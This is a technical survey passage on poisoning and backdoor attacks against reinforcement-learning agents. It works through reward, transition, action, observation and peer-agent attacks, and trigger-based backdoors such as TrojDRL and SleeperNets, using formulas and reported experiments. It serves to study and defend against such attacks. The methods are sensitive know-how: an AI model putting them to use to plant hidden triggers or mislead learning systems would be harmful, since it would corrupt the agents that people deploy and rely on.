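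An attacker who can falsify rewards only in state 2 can still teach the wrong rule for state 1. Lowering the reward for "right" in state 2 to slightly below −1.639 makes state 2 worth less than −1, so an agent at the wall prefers to stay. The attacker also has to lower the reward for "left" in state 2 a little to keep "right" the better action there.

Huang and Zhu derived a test that uses only the transition probabilities, the discount factor and the target policy. If an attacker's set of states passes, the attacker can teach the target policy regardless of the true rewards. Otherwise, success depends on those rewards.

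### Thresholds from the action gap

This analysis doesn't cover an attacker who changes tactics during training, because the false reward for a given action is then no longer constant and the table may never converge. Zhang and colleagues extended the guarantee to any sequence of false rewards within the cap $|\delta_t|\le\Delta$. Their proof compares the attacked agent with two imaginary learners that take the same steps, one whose rewards are always $\Delta$ too high and one whose rewards are always $\Delta$ too low. The attacked agent's Q-values stay between those of the two learners, which converge to $Q^*+\Delta/(1-\gamma)$ and $Q^*-\Delta/(1-\gamma)$.

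An attacker can therefore close an action gap of at most $2\Delta/(1-\gamma)$, by raising one action as far as possible and lowering the other as far as possible. Zhang and colleagues derive two safety thresholds from this:

$$\Delta_1=\tfrac{1-\gamma}{2}\times(\text{smallest action gap in any state}),$$

$$\Delta_2=\tfrac{1-\gamma}{2}\times(\text{largest gap that the target policy has to overturn}).$$

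Below $\Delta_1$, the agent eventually learns the correct policy everywhere. Below $\Delta_2$, it eventually rejects the target policy in at least one state, but it may still learn some other wrong rule.

On the chain, the target policy has to overturn only the gap in state 1, which is also the smallest, so both thresholds are $0.05\times0.1385=0.0069$. If the attacker instead wants "left" in state 4, where the gap is 0.361, the thresholds differ because $\Delta_2$ rises to 0.018. An attacker with a cap of 0.01 could not teach that rule, but the theorem doesn't rule out a mistake at the wall.

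In the other direction, the non-adaptive attack of Zhang and colleagues is certain to succeed if the cap exceeds

$$\Delta_3=\tfrac{1+\gamma}{2}\times(\text{largest gap that the target policy has to overturn}),$$

which is 0.132 on the chain. $\Delta_3$ is 19 times $\Delta_2$ when $\gamma=0.9$ and 199 times when $\gamma=0.99$. The theorems leave everything in between undecided.

#### How tight the thresholds are

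The lower threshold is cautious because it assumes the attacker can raise "left" by $10\Delta$ and lower "right" by $10\Delta$ at the same time. The first change requires adding $\Delta$ to every later reward, and the second requires subtracting it from every later reward. These changes conflict because an agent that bumps into the wall once and then leaves collects the same later rewards as one that leaves at once. The episode also ends four moves after the agent leaves the wall, so the attacker can lower only four rewards on that route.

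The upper threshold isn't tight either. An attacker who spreads the change over five rewards needs to change each by only slightly more than 0.103, and no fixed set of false rewards works with smaller changes.

| Cap on each change | What follows on the chain |
|---|---|
| Below 0.0069 | The agent eventually goes right at the wall, whatever the attacker does |
| 0.0069 to 0.103 | No fixed false rewards make the target policy optimal; the theorems do not settle whether changing ones can enforce it |
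| 0.103 to 0.132 | Suitable fixed false rewards exist, but the general construction does not find them |
| Above 0.132 | The general construction works |

In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, attacks also worked with a cap of 0.1, which they take as evidence that their thresholds are not tight. Since 0.1 is just under the minimum for fixed false rewards, the result may be partly due to the length of the test. The experiments counted rounds of disagreement over 100,000 steps, but under the theorem, an attack is feasible only if the agent disagrees with the target policy finitely many times in an endless run. The experiments also kept the learning rate at 0.9, whereas the theorem assumes that it shrinks.

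The safety guarantee is similarly limited. The agent is safe only "eventually", with no bound on how long that takes. Calculating the threshold also requires the true Q-values, which a defender cannot get from an agent trained only on falsified rewards.

### When false rewards must look normal

A cap limits how far an attacker can move each reward. Many systems instead restrict the range of the resulting reward. A star rating, for example, must lie between one and five even after an attack. Rangi and colleagues studied rewards that must stay between 0 and 1. To keep the total interference low, they allowed the attacker to tamper only when the agent departs from the target policy.

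They found an example with two states in which such an attacker cannot succeed by changing rewards. Episodes last two steps, and at each step the agent either stays where it is or switches to the other state. Staying earns 0.25 in the first state and 0.6 in the second, while switching earns 1. The attacker wants the agent always to stay.

From the first state, the target policy stays twice and earns $0.25+0.25=0.5$. The agent could instead switch and then stay. The attacker can cut the reward for switching to 0 but no lower, and it can't change the reward of 0.6 for staying in the second state, because staying is what it wants the agent to do. Switching first therefore earns at least 0.6, which is at least 0.1 more than the target policy earns.

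Overriding the agent's actions doesn't work either. If the attacker turns the switch into a stay, the agent remains in the first state and earns 0.5. The target policy earns the same amount, but it has to earn more for the attack to succeed. If the attacker lets the switch go ahead, the agent earns 1.6.

Combining the two kinds of interference works. When the agent tries to switch, the attacker makes it stay and reports a reward of 0. The agent then earns $0+0.25=0.25$ and learns that obeying earns twice as much. Rangi and colleagues proved that this method works in every environment where the target actions earn more than the minimum reward on average. The method uses only the target policy, so the attacker doesn't need to know the environment. For a learner whose regret grows like the square root of the number of episodes, the total interference grows at about the same rate, and no attack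 can succeed against every such learner with substantially less interference.

On the chain, limiting reported rewards to the true range of −0.1 to 0.9 is a surprisingly strong protection. An attacker who penalises only wrong actions needs to report about −1.485 when the agent goes right at the wall, but that move already earns the lowest permitted reward and can't be penalised further. Even the combined attack produces only a tie, since bumping into the wall also earns the minimum. Raising the reward for bumping would work within the range, but the attacker would have to keep altering rewards indefinitely.

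Rangi and colleagues show that an attacker can teach the wrong rule with false rewards alone if rewards have no fixed range. The attacker penalises each departure from that rule by more than the agent could gain from the departure in the rest of the episode.

### An exact test for linear environments

These results show that some environments resist attacks that change little, but they don't identify which ones. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues do so for linear Markov decision processes. In such an environment, a list of $d$ numbers $\phi(s,a)$, called features, describes each pair of state and action. The reward at step $h$ of an episode is a weighted sum of the features, $\phi(s,a)^\top\theta_h$, and the probabilities of the next state are also linear in them.

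An attack is harder when the agent assumes that rewards are linear, because the attacker can't change the learned reward for each action independently. Suppose an agent drives at 20, 40 or 60 kilometres an hour and assumes that its reward is a straight-line function of speed. An attacker wants it to choose 40. Whatever rewards the attacker reports, the agent fits a straight line to them. If the line slopes, its highest point is at 20 or 60, and if it is flat, all three speeds tie. The attacker can therefore teach the agent that 20 or 60 is best, but can't make 40 the single best speed.

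#### The optimisation problem

The test searches for false reward weights $\theta_h^\dagger$ that give the target policy the largest possible lead $\epsilon$:

$$\begin{aligned}
\epsilon^*=\max_{\epsilon,\,\theta^\dagger}\ \epsilon\quad\text{so that}\quad
& Q_{\theta^\dagger}(s,\pi^\dagger(s))\ \ge\ Q_{\theta^\dagger}(s,a)+\epsilon,\\
& \phi(s,\pi^\dagger(s))^\top\theta_h^\dagger=\phi(s,\pi^\dagger(s))^\top\theta_h,\\
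& \|\theta_h^\dagger\|_2\le\sqrt d .
\end{aligned}$$

The first constraint requires the target action to beat every other action by at least $\epsilon$ under the false rewards. The second keeps the reward for each target action at its true value, so the attacker changes no rewards while the agent follows the target policy. Both apply only in states that the target policy can reach, because an agent that has learned the policy never visits other states. The third constraint limits the size of the false weights at every step. The problem is a convex quadratic program, so standard software can solve it quickly.

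By the theorem, the environment is attackable exactly when $\epsilon^*>0$. "Attackable" means that for any no-regret learner, there is an attack that makes the learner follow the target policy in all but a vanishing share of episodes, at a total cost that grows more slowly than the number of episodes $T$. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues call the environment intrinsically robust if $\epsilon^*\le0$.

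If every state-action pair has its own feature, as in a table, the attacker can set each reward separately. Large enough penalties then always satisfy the first two constraints, so only the limit on size can make $\epsilon^*$ negative. This happens in the two-state example of Rangi and colleagues, where rewards must lie between 0 and 1 and the best margin is $0.5-0.6=-0.1$.

#### Why the margin decides

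If $\epsilon^*$ is positive, the attacker reports the false rewards only when the agent departs from the target policy. A no-regret learner departs from it less and less often, so the attacker needs to falsify few rewards, as with the penalties of Rakhsha and colleagues.

For the other direction, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues use LSVI-UCB, a learner that fits linear Q-values and adds a bonus for actions it has little data on. Suppose an attack with little total falsification made it follow the target policy almost always. The learner would then take the target actions so often, and with so little falsification on average, that its estimates for them would approach the truth. Since it keeps choosing them, its estimates for the alternatives cannot be higher. Those estimates could be used to construct reward weights that satisfy all three constraints with a margin of at least zero, which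 is impossible if $\epsilon^*$ is negative. A margin of exactly zero also counts as robust, because the definition of success requires the target action to be strictly better.

This half of the proof shows only that at least one ordinary learner resists every attack that uses little interference, which is a narrower result than the phrase "intrinsically robust" suggests. Another learner in the same environment might still be misled. The result also doesn't cover an attacker who is willing to keep interfering.

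That difference affects how the theorem compares with the earlier thresholds. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues state that if a cap on each change replaces the third constraint, their margin becomes $\tfrac{2}{1+\gamma}(\Delta-\Delta_3)$, and so turns positive at the threshold of Zhang and colleagues. With a cap of 0.2 on the chain, this gives 0.072, which is the lead of "left" over "right" in the non-adaptive attack. But that attack raises the reward for every bump, which the second constraint forbids. If the reward for bumping has to stay at −0.1, the attacker needs a penalty of 1.385, far above the cap. With a cap of 0.2, the chain is therefore vulnerable only to an attacker who can keep changing rewards forever.

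### Does the test predict real attacks?

Few tasks of practical interest are linear. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues therefore used CTRL, which trains neural networks to find features under which a task is approximately linear. Training is partly random, so each run produces different features, and the same task can be vulnerable in one run and robust in another. For each of three simulated control tasks, they collected 100 sets of features with a positive margin and 100 without, and attacked the learner for up to 20,000 episodes.

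They judged each attack by the agent's behaviour. The target policy for HalfCheetah was to run backwards, so the attack succeeded if the robot's average velocity was negative. In MountainCar, the car had to spend its time on the wrong side of the starting point, and in Pendulum, the rod had to stay within 5 degrees of horizontal instead of standing upright.

| Task | Predicted vulnerable: attack reached its goal | Predicted robust: attack failed |
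|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 100% | 91% |
| MountainCar | 98% | 88% |
| Pendulum | 97% | 93% |

The results were 98% and 93% on a fourth task, a small grid with holes in the ice. The total change the attacker made to the rewards also followed the prediction. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues fitted a straight line to this total early in training and checked whether the later total stayed below the line. It did in every vulnerable case, but it did not in 92 to 95% of the robust cases in the three control tasks.

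The test's predictions are much better than guessing, but the attack still reached its goal in 7 to 12% of the control-task representations that the test had classified as robust. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which rules out only attacks that succeed with little manipulation, but a defender who relied on the test would have had a misled agent in about one in ten of these cases.

Another reason for caution is that Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues stopped some CTRL runs early and adjusted the settings by hand to get enough robust cases. Features from an unfinished run may describe the task poorly, so an agent that relies on them could fail to learn the attacker's policy because it would fail to learn any policy. A comparison with unattacked agents on the same features would help to distinguish robustness from poor features, but the reported success rates don't include one.

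The guarantee covers the learned representation, not the task behind it, so HalfCheetah itself can't be called robust if it yields both verdicts. Noise can also change the verdict. In tests on artificial linear environments, noise in the reward weights hardly affected clear cases, but when the margin was within 0.1 of zero, agreement fell to 60% at the highest noise level. Even small noise in the features often reversed the verdict, and CTRL has to estimate those features.

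Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues also plot how close the agent's policy came to the target, measured by the distance between the weights of the two neural networks. This distance is weak evidence about behaviour, because reordering the units inside a network changes its weights but not its output. Two networks can therefore have very different weights and act identically. The success rates in the table don't depend on this measure.

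### Designing rewards that are harder to poison

Zhang and colleagues suggest a defence that follows from their thresholds, which is to design the rewards so that the best action in each state beats the others by a wide margin. In the chain, the designer could subtract 1 for bumping into the wall instead of 0.1. Without an attack, the agent would still go right everywhere, but the action gap at the wall would grow from 0.139 to 1.039. An attacker would then need a cap of at least 0.052, up from 0.0069, to have any chance of teaching "left" there, and the cap that guarantees success would rise from 0.132 to 0.987. The penalty for an attacker who never touches the target actions would rise from 1.385 to 10.385.

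The agent would gain less protection against other wrong rules. State 2 would have the smallest gap, 0.292, so the threshold below which the agent is safe everywhere would only double, to about 0.015.

Multiplying every reward by ten would also make every gap ten times larger, but this helps only if the attacker's cap stays the same. A hacker who can shift a signal by a fixed amount would be relatively weaker, but a user who gives dishonest ratings would not, because the false ratings are also multiplied by ten. Standard potential-based reward shaping doesn't change the gaps, because it shifts the values of all actions in a state by the same amount.

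To widen a gap on purpose, the designer has to know which action is wrong. This is easy when the wrong action is moving into a wall, but a designer who knew the wrong action in every state would have little need for reinforcement learning. A mistaken penalty would help the attacker by steering the agent away from a useful action.

The designer also cannot ignore a small gap just because the two actions are almost equally good. Repeating the mistake at the wall of the chain reduces the return by ten times the gap, and with a discount factor of 0.99 a repeated mistake can reduce it by a hundred times the gap.

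## Can an agent be misled while its rewards stay true?

An attacker can mislead an agent without changing its rewards, so checking the rewards won't expose the attack. The reward is only one part of what a Q-learner uses to update its table. An attacker can change where an action leads, which action the environment carries out, or which state the agent sees. If other agents share the environment, controlling one of them may be enough. The rewards still match what happened, but the agent learns the wrong rule from them.

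### Actions that lead somewhere worse

An attacker who controls the transitions can make an action less attractive by making it lead to worse states. For each non-target action, Rakhsha and colleagues take probability away from the best next states and give it to the state with the lowest value under the target policy. If the rewards stay true and the attacker leaves the target actions alone, the target policy becomes the only optimal one when

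$$R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}\hat P(s'\mid s,a)\,V^{\pi^\dagger}(s')\;<\;V^{\pi^\dagger}(s)$$

for every state and every non-target action. Here $\hat P$ stands for the altered transition probabilities, and $V^{\pi^\dagger}$ is the value of following the target policy. A required margin makes the condition stricter.

This method can't teach the agent to stay at the wall in the five-state chain. Bumping into the wall forever is worth −1, the worst possible outcome there. Even if every attempt to go right left the agent at the wall, "right" would be worth $-0.1+0.9\times(-1)=-1$, the same as "left". Every other misleading rule in the chain also keeps the agent from the goal forever, so the method can't teach those rules either, for the same reason.

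Suppose the chain also has a pit, where the agent loses 0.2 per step and can never leave, so being there is worth −2. If the attacker makes slightly more than 61% of the moves right from state 1 end in the pit, moving right becomes worth less than −1 and the agent learns to stay at the wall. The losses in the pit are real, but in the true environment moving right doesn't lead there.

#### Transitions compared with rewards

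Rakhsha and colleagues count each shift in probability twice, once where the attacker removes it and once where they add it. The pit attack therefore changes the transitions by 1.21, while the reward penalty that teaches the same rule is 1.385. Their experiments weight reward changes three times as heavily as transition changes. With that weighting, the penalty would count as 4.16 and the pit attack would stay at 1.21.

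They found that changing both rewards and transitions could require much less total weighted change than changing either alone. The best joint attack can't require more than the best single one, because it could always change only rewards or only transitions. The size of the reduction depends partly on the weights.

On a test environment with four states, the transitions-only attack became impossible once the required margin exceeded 0.75, while the attacks that could change rewards were always possible. On a version with 100 states, the joint attack took 273 seconds to compute, compared with 0.6 seconds for the rewards-only attack. Forbidding changes to the target actions cut the joint attack's time to 1.3 seconds, because the attacker can then solve a separate, simpler problem for each non-target action in each state.

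These calculations require the attacker to know the transition probabilities. Li, Zhang and Wu (2024), in *Online Poisoning Attack Against Reinforcement Learning under Black-box Environments*, drop this requirement. Their attacker intercepts the agent's data and sometimes replaces the recorded next state with a random one that the same action could have reached. This would change nothing in the chain, where each action has only one possible outcome, but in their maze each move has a 70% chance of leaving the agent where it is. The agent learned the target action in the maze, but the attacker also falsified rewards, so the experiment doesn't show that false next states alone are enough.

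### Changing the terrain

An attacker who cannot set each transition probability may still be able to change the physical conditions of the training environment. *Transferable Environment Poisoning* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) studies an agent that crosses a grid of cells at different heights. A move's chance of success depends on the height difference between the two cells, and the attacker can change the heights.

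In one grid, the agent loses 1 unit of reward with each step and can finish at either of two goals, worth 1 and 2. It normally prefers the goal worth 1, and the attacker wants it to go to the other. When a move fails, the agent stays where it is and still loses 1, so failures make a route less rewarding. The attacker raised one move's chance of failing by 79 percentage points. If that move had always succeeded before, it would now take about five attempts on average, with a loss of 1 for each.

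The attacker changes the heights at regular intervals in response to the agent's current policy. It learns which changes to make through reinforcement learning, with a penalty for departing from the natural terrain or leaving the agent far from the target policy. Changing one cell's height affects every move into or out of that cell, so the attacker has less precise control than in Rakhsha and colleagues' calculations.

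On a grid of uneven terrain, this attack captured 95% of the target states by the end of training. The adaptive reward attacks of Zhang and colleagues captured 85% with the Fast Adaptive Attack and 40% without it. These results are little help in judging which attack needs less interference, because changes to heights and rewards have no common scale. A change of 79 percentage points is also large for an attack meant to be stealthy.

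#### Transfer to other learners

The best policy in an environment doesn't depend on the algorithm used to find it. Xu and colleagues therefore expected an attacker trained against one learner to succeed against others. They tested Q-learning, Sarsa (which learns from the action the agent actually takes next) and Monte Carlo learning (which waits for the total reward of an episode). Every attacker captured more than 80% of the target states within 3,000 steps against all three learners.

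The attacker trained against Q-learning did best, and the one trained against Monte Carlo learning did worst. Xu and colleagues think this is partly because the Q-learner explored more and so gave the attacker more varied practice. They didn't vary exploration separately, so the difference could have another cause. When the attacker also had to infer the victim's policy from its movements, it eventually did as well as one that could read the policy, but took longer.

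### Carrying out a different action

The attacker can also replace the agent's action before it takes effect, without changing the environment. The agent then receives the true reward for the action that was carried out but credits it to the action it chose.

Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between action A, which gives a reward of 1, and action B, which gives 0, and an attacker wants it to prefer B. If the attacker only carries out B whenever the agent chooses A, both actions appear to give 0. To make B look better, the attacker must also carry out A whenever the agent chooses B. The agent then learns that B gives 1. It earns the full reward throughout training and starts earning 0 only when the swapping ends. Until then, the attacker has to intervene at every step.

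A third action, C, with a reward of −1, lets the attacker intervene much less. Whenever the agent chooses A, the attacker carries out C instead, and it doesn't interfere when the agent chooses B. A now appears to give −1, while B gives 0. As the agent settles on B, the attacker intervenes less and less often.

Liu and Lai (2021), in *Provably Efficient Black-Box Action Poisoning Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning*, introduced this kind of attack. Their attacker starts without knowing the environment. Against a learner called UCB-H, the attack cost grows only logarithmically with the length of training. For other learners, the number of interventions is at most of the order

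$$H\,R(T)+|S|\,|A|\,H^4\log(|S|\,|A|\,T),$$

where $R(T)$ is the learner's regret over $T$ steps and $H$ is the length of an episode. The first term comes from the learner's own departures from the target policy, and the second from the attacker's search for a bad action to substitute.

The guarantee requires the target action to be better than the worst action in every state. With only two actions, no misleading rule can meet this condition, because a policy that takes the better of two actions in every state is already optimal. The attack can't teach "left" at the wall of the chain unless the attacker keeps swapping the two actions. Rangi and colleagues avoid this limit by adding false rewards. Rathbun and colleagues exploit the same difference between chosen and executed actions in their malicious simulator.

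#### Continuous actions

For continuous actions, Luo and colleagues make the target a neighbourhood, the set of actions within their chosen radius. When the agent chooses an action outside it, the attacker carries out the worst available action instead. An attacker who knows the environment needs at most

$$\frac{\text{Regret}+2H^2\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)\,\text{Regret}}}{\Delta_{\min}}$$

interventions, with probability at least $1-\delta$. $\Delta_{\min}$ is the smallest advantage, in any state, of the best policy inside the neighbourhoods over the worst action. A wider radius may increase this advantage and so make the attack cheaper.

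An attacker who doesn't know the environment has to find the worst action by trial and error. Luo and colleagues' method divides the range of actions into smaller and smaller pieces, concentrating on those that may have the lowest value. The search requires extra interventions, but their number grows more slowly than the number of episodes.

The guarantee for this attacker is also harder to satisfy, because the attacker's choice of substitute changes during the search and so the agent's environment changes too. The theorem therefore uses dynamic regret, which compares the agent with the best policy for each episode. A learner that does well in a fixed environment may have high dynamic regret.

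Luo and colleagues tested the attacks on a slider that moves along a rail and a vehicle that moves on a plane. The trained sliders chose an action within the radius in 98.6 to 99.9% of the tested states, compared with about 6% for a random choice. For the vehicle, the result depended on the learning algorithm. Agents trained with TD3 matched the target in at least 98.6% of states, while those trained with DDPG matched it in 71 to 84%, and did so less often as training continued.

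The target policy generated the states for these tests. High agreement therefore shows that an agent would imitate the target in states the target visits, but not what the agent would do in other states.

### Recording experience under the wrong state

An attacker who controls what the agent sees can pair a true reward with a false state. In the chain, suppose the agent bumps into the wall and the attacker reports that it has arrived in state 3. The reward is still −0.1, but the agent calculates the value of "left" at the wall as $-0.1+0.9\times0.71=0.539$, which is more than the 0.385 for "right".

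The false report also affects later updates. The agent receives a report that it is in state 3, goes right and arrives in state 2. If the attacker now shows the true state, the agent lowers its estimate for going right in state 3. The attacker therefore has to plan a sequence of false observations so that it doesn't damage rules that should stay intact.

Behzadan and Munir's policy induction attack used false observations to make an agent lose at Pong. In *Execute Order 66*, Foley, Goldstein and colleagues (2022) wanted an agent to make a mistake in one chosen state and play normally elsewhere. The agent doesn't meet that state during training, so training wouldn't change the state's entries in a table of Q-values. But a neural network uses the same parameters for every state, so training on one image can change its output for another.

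Training adjusts the parameters along a gradient, the direction that most quickly reduces the network's error. The attacker calculates a second gradient, which would teach the wrong action in the target state, and alters training images until the two point in similar directions. The measure the attacker minimises is

$$1-\frac{g_{\text{train}}\cdot g_{\text{target}}}{\|g_{\text{train}}\|\,\|g_{\text{target}}\|},$$

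which is zero when the directions match. Ordinary training on the altered images then also teaches the mistake, although the attacker hasn't changed any rewards or actions.

#### Results on two Atari games

In Breakout, which has four actions, the attack could make the agent take any of them in the target state without lowering its overall performance. The attacker changed each colour value by at most 1 on a scale from 0 to 255.

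Seaquest has 18 actions and was harder. In the chosen state, unattacked agents took the action "move up and right while firing" 72% of the time. They averaged 1,696 points per game. The attacker altered a quarter of the training images. The table shows how often the attacked agents took the target action in that state, and their average scores, under two limits on how much the attacker could change each colour value.

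| Target action | Frequency, limit of 1 | Score, limit of 1 | Frequency, limit of 8 | Score, limit of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 77.4% | 1,126 | 92.5% | 948 |
| Down | 30.1% | 951 | 65.6% | 858 |
| Up and right | 76.3% | 1,979 | 88.0% | 2,139 |
| Down and left | 78.6% | 927 | 85.3% | 842 |

The attack taught the agents the chosen mistakes, but the damage spread beyond one state. With the larger limit, three of the four groups lost between 44% and 50% of their score. The exception was the group that learned to move up and right, which is close to what the unattacked agents did.

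The attacker also has to read the network's parameters throughout training. When Foley and colleagues calculated the changes on a different network and altered all the training images for Breakout, with a limit of 8, the agents never took any of the four target actions. The 2022 experiments therefore show what an attacker with access to the network could do, but not that someone who could only supply images would succeed.

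### Hiding the true environment

An agent that knows how the attacker altered its training can sometimes undo the damage. If the attacker always swaps "left" and "right" in the chain, for example, the agent can swap them back after training.

In *Provably Invincible Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Lu, Lai and Xu (2025) prevent this by making the attack random. Suppose the controls in the true environment are equally likely to be normal or reversed, and the attacker tosses a coin before training to decide which version the agent will see. Training then gives the agent no information about the true controls, even if it knows about the coin toss. In the chain, an agent using the wrong controls walks into the wall forever, so one that starts at the wall gets 0.385 half the time and −1 the other half, an average of −0.31.

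Lu and colleagues prove that the agent's expected loss is at least $c\,P_e$. $P_e$ is the lowest probability of error that any method could achieve in guessing the true environment, and $c$ is the least the agent can lose by following the wrong policy. The probability of error satisfies

$$H(P_e)+P_e\log|\Omega|\;\ge\;H(X)-I(X;Y),$$

where $\Omega$ is the set of possible environments. $H$ measures uncertainty, so $H(X)$ is how uncertain the agent is about the true environment $X$ before training. $I(X;Y)$ is how much the training environment $Y$ reveals about it. The attacker tries to bring $I(X;Y)$ to zero within a budget.

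The bound can be loose. With two equally likely environments and no information, the agent guesses wrong half the time, but the inequality guarantees only about 23%. In an example with three states, Lu and colleagues calculated directly that the agent lost 44.3% of the value it would have achieved without the attack.

This attack has no target policy. The attacker wants the agent to be unable to tell whether its rule is right, while the other attackers want it to be confident in a particular wrong rule. In half the runs of the coin-toss example, the agent trains in the true environment and learns the right rule. Calling the attack "invincible" assumes that the agent gets no other information. An agent that kept learning after training could discover the true controls from its first move.

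### Learning from another agent's behaviour

When two agents share an environment, the best action for one often depends on what the other does. *Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Mohammadi, Nöther and colleagues, 2023) studies an attacker who controls one agent, the peer, while the other, the victim, is being trained. The peer makes only moves that the environment allows, and the victim receives its true reward for each outcome.

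In their simplest example, the peer chooses $a$ or $b$, and the victim chooses $a$, $b$ or nothing. The victim earns 1 if it matches the peer, $r$ if it does nothing, and 0 otherwise. Normally, the peer always chooses $a$, so the victim learns to choose $a$ too. The attacker wants the victim to do nothing instead.

If $r=0.6$, the attacker can succeed by making the peer less predictable. If the peer chooses $a$ slightly less than 60% of the time and $b$ otherwise, matching either action earns less than 0.6 on average, so the victim does best by doing nothing. If $r$ is 0.5 or less, the attack is impossible, because the peer must choose one action at least half the time and the victim can match it. An attacker who could change rewards would only have to raise $r$ above 1.

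#### Feasibility and cost

Mohammadi and colleagues proved that deciding whether a peer can teach a given target policy is NP-hard in general. The peer's behaviour affects both the victim's rewards and how often the victim visits each state, and these effects interact. An attacker needs to solve only the case at hand, so the result doesn't mean that such attacks are rare or that any particular system is safe from them.

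The problem becomes tractable if the peer affects the victim's rewards but not the transitions, and the victim visits every state under the target policy. The attacker can then use a linear program to find the peer behaviour that gives the target policy its largest guaranteed lead. The attack is possible if this lead is at least the required margin.

Mohammadi and colleagues measure the attack cost by how far the peer's action probabilities move from their normal values, and they prove upper and lower limits on the lowest possible cost. In the example with $r=0.6$, the probability of $a$ falls by 0.4 and that of $b$ rises by 0.4, so the cost is just over 0.8. If the required margin is close to zero, the general limits for this example are 0.2 and 1.6, which are correct but not very precise.

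For larger problems, the attacker searches for a suitable peer policy through a series of small changes. In one test, the victim decided how much stock a warehouse should buy, and the attacker controlled only customer demand. The attacker wanted the victim to restock to exactly seven items. Small changes worked more reliably than large ones, because altering demand also alters which stock levels the victim encounters. The attack became harder when the peer followed the attacker's policy only part of the time, and when the victim would accept a policy slightly below the best.

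## How can a misleading rule stay hidden until a trigger appears?

An agent that has learned to walk into a wall does so whenever it stands beside it, so anyone who tests the agent in that state will see the wrong rule. An agent with a backdoor follows the wrong rule only when a signal the attacker chose is present. Until then it does its task properly, so the victim has no reason not to deploy it.

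### One agent, two sets of states

Suppose the chain of five states has a lamp that is always off in normal use. An attacker who can switch it on during training doubles the number of states the agent meets, because the lamp can now be off or on at each position. The attacker wants the agent to go right when the lamp is off and left when it is on.

Formally, the agent trains in an enlarged environment

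$$M'=(S\cup S_\delta,\;A,\;T',\;R',\;\gamma),$$

where $S$ contains the ordinary states, $S_\delta$ contains a triggered copy of each, $A$ is the set of actions, and $T'$ and $R'$ are the altered transitions and rewards. After each step the agent finds itself in a triggered copy with a small probability $\beta$, the poisoning rate.

A Q-learner has separate table entries for "state 3, lamp off" and "state 3, lamp on", so it can learn opposite rules for them. A neural network can learn the same distinction without separate entries if the trigger is easy to recognise.

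Triggered and ordinary states still affect each other, because the value of each state depends on the states that follow it. In a triggered state, the agent may reject the target action because of its later consequences. False rewards in triggered states can also raise the value of the ordinary states that lead to them, and so change how the agent does its real task.

### Fixed rewards for the target action

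TrojDRL, the first backdoor attack on agents with neural networks, gives the agent a fixed reward of +1 for the target action and −1 for any other when the trigger is present. Kiourti and colleagues tested it on six Atari games, with a small patch in a corner of the screen as the trigger. The attacker altered 20,000 of 80 million training states, and the trained agents took the target action 99 to 100% of the time when the patch was present.

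Without the patch, the backdoored agents played about as well as normal ones. In Breakout, a normal agent lasted 613 steps on average before losing a life, and agents with a targeted backdoor lasted 621 or 660. With the patch constantly on screen, the backdoored agents lasted about 25 steps, roughly the time between two hits of the ball. The patch did not harm a normal agent, which lasted 723 steps with it.

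An attacker who could also force the agent's actions during training did barely better than one who changed only the images and rewards. Kiourti and colleagues also tried rewarding random actions in triggered states. Agents trained this way lost a life after about 20 steps, but the attack required altering more states.

On the chain, fixed rewards work if the lamp seldom lights up. In state 3 with the lamp on, "left" earns 1 and leads to a state worth 0.539, for a total of 1.485 after discounting. "Right" earns −1 and leads to a state worth 0.9, for a total of −0.19. The same rewards would fail if the goal gave a reward of 100 instead of 1, because going left would delay the goal by two steps and lose 17.3, while the false rewards favour "left" by only 2.

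A false reward of 10 would be enough for that richer chain, but on the original chain it could spoil the agent's normal behaviour, because an agent that earns 10 for each obedient step has a reason to stay and wait for the lamp. If the lamp lit up on more than about 2% of steps, the agent would earn the most by never entering the goal. With a false reward of 1, the threshold is 19%.

Rathbun and colleagues proved in the SleeperNets paper that no fixed reward size works for every task. For any size, there is a task in which the agent rejects the target action, and another in which it accepts the action but takes a needlessly long route in normal use, because more steps give it more chances to earn the reward.

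### Rewards adjusted to the outcome

SleeperNets removes both problems by fitting each false reward to what happens next. In a triggered state, the agent receives

$$R'=\mathbf 1[a=a^+]-\gamma V(s'),$$

where $a^+$ is the target action and $V(s')$ is the value of the next state. The subtraction cancels everything the agent will earn later, so the target action is always worth 1 and any other action 0. In state 3 with the lamp on, the false reward is 0.515 for "left" and −0.81 for "right".

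A second correction keeps the values of the ordinary states unchanged. Once the agent has learned the target action, state 3 is worth 1 with the lamp on and 0.71 with it off. The attacker therefore subtracts 0.261 from the reward for the step into state 3 with the lamp on. Going right from state 2 is then worth $-0.361+0.9\times1=0.539$, the same as before.

With these rewards, every policy has the same value in the ordinary states of the enlarged environment as in the true environment, and the best policy always takes the target action in triggered states. The proof requires that triggered states never occur naturally. If the lamp sometimes came on in normal use, the attacker's rewards would conflict with the true ones.

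An attacker doesn't know $V(s')$ in advance and estimates it from the finished episode, which is why SleeperNets is an outer-loop attack.

Rathbun and colleagues tested SleeperNets on Breakout, Q\*bert, a racing game, a motorway merging task, a simulated robot car and bitcoin trading. The attacker could add the trigger to between 0.005% and 0.5% of steps, depending on the task. SleeperNets reached a 100% attack success rate in all six tasks, and its agents scored at least 96.5% of the normal return. The success rate of a version of TrojDRL that doesn't force actions ranged from 57% in the motorway task to 99.8% in Breakout. In the racing game, that version succeeded 73% of the time, but its agent scored only 27% of the normal return.

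These are the best results among several settings for each attack, and SleeperNets had more settings to choose from. In the separate results, cancelling later consequences mattered more in some tasks than in others. In the racing game, success was 22 to 23% without the term that cancels them and 97 to 100% with the full term. On the motorway, SleeperNets exceeded 95% without the term when the fixed part of the reward was large. In that case, its main remaining difference from TrojDRL was the correction to the preceding step.

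### When false rewards must stay in the normal range

The adjusted rewards can become very large. *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Rathbun, Oprea and Amato, 2024) found that SleeperNets and TrojDRL produced rewards from −5 to 6 in Q\*bert, where normal rewards lie between 0 and 1. A victim could detect both attacks by flagging rewards outside the normal range, or stop them by clipping those rewards. Kiourti and colleagues had treated −1 to 1 as the normal range, but a reward of −1 stands out in a game that never gives negative rewards.

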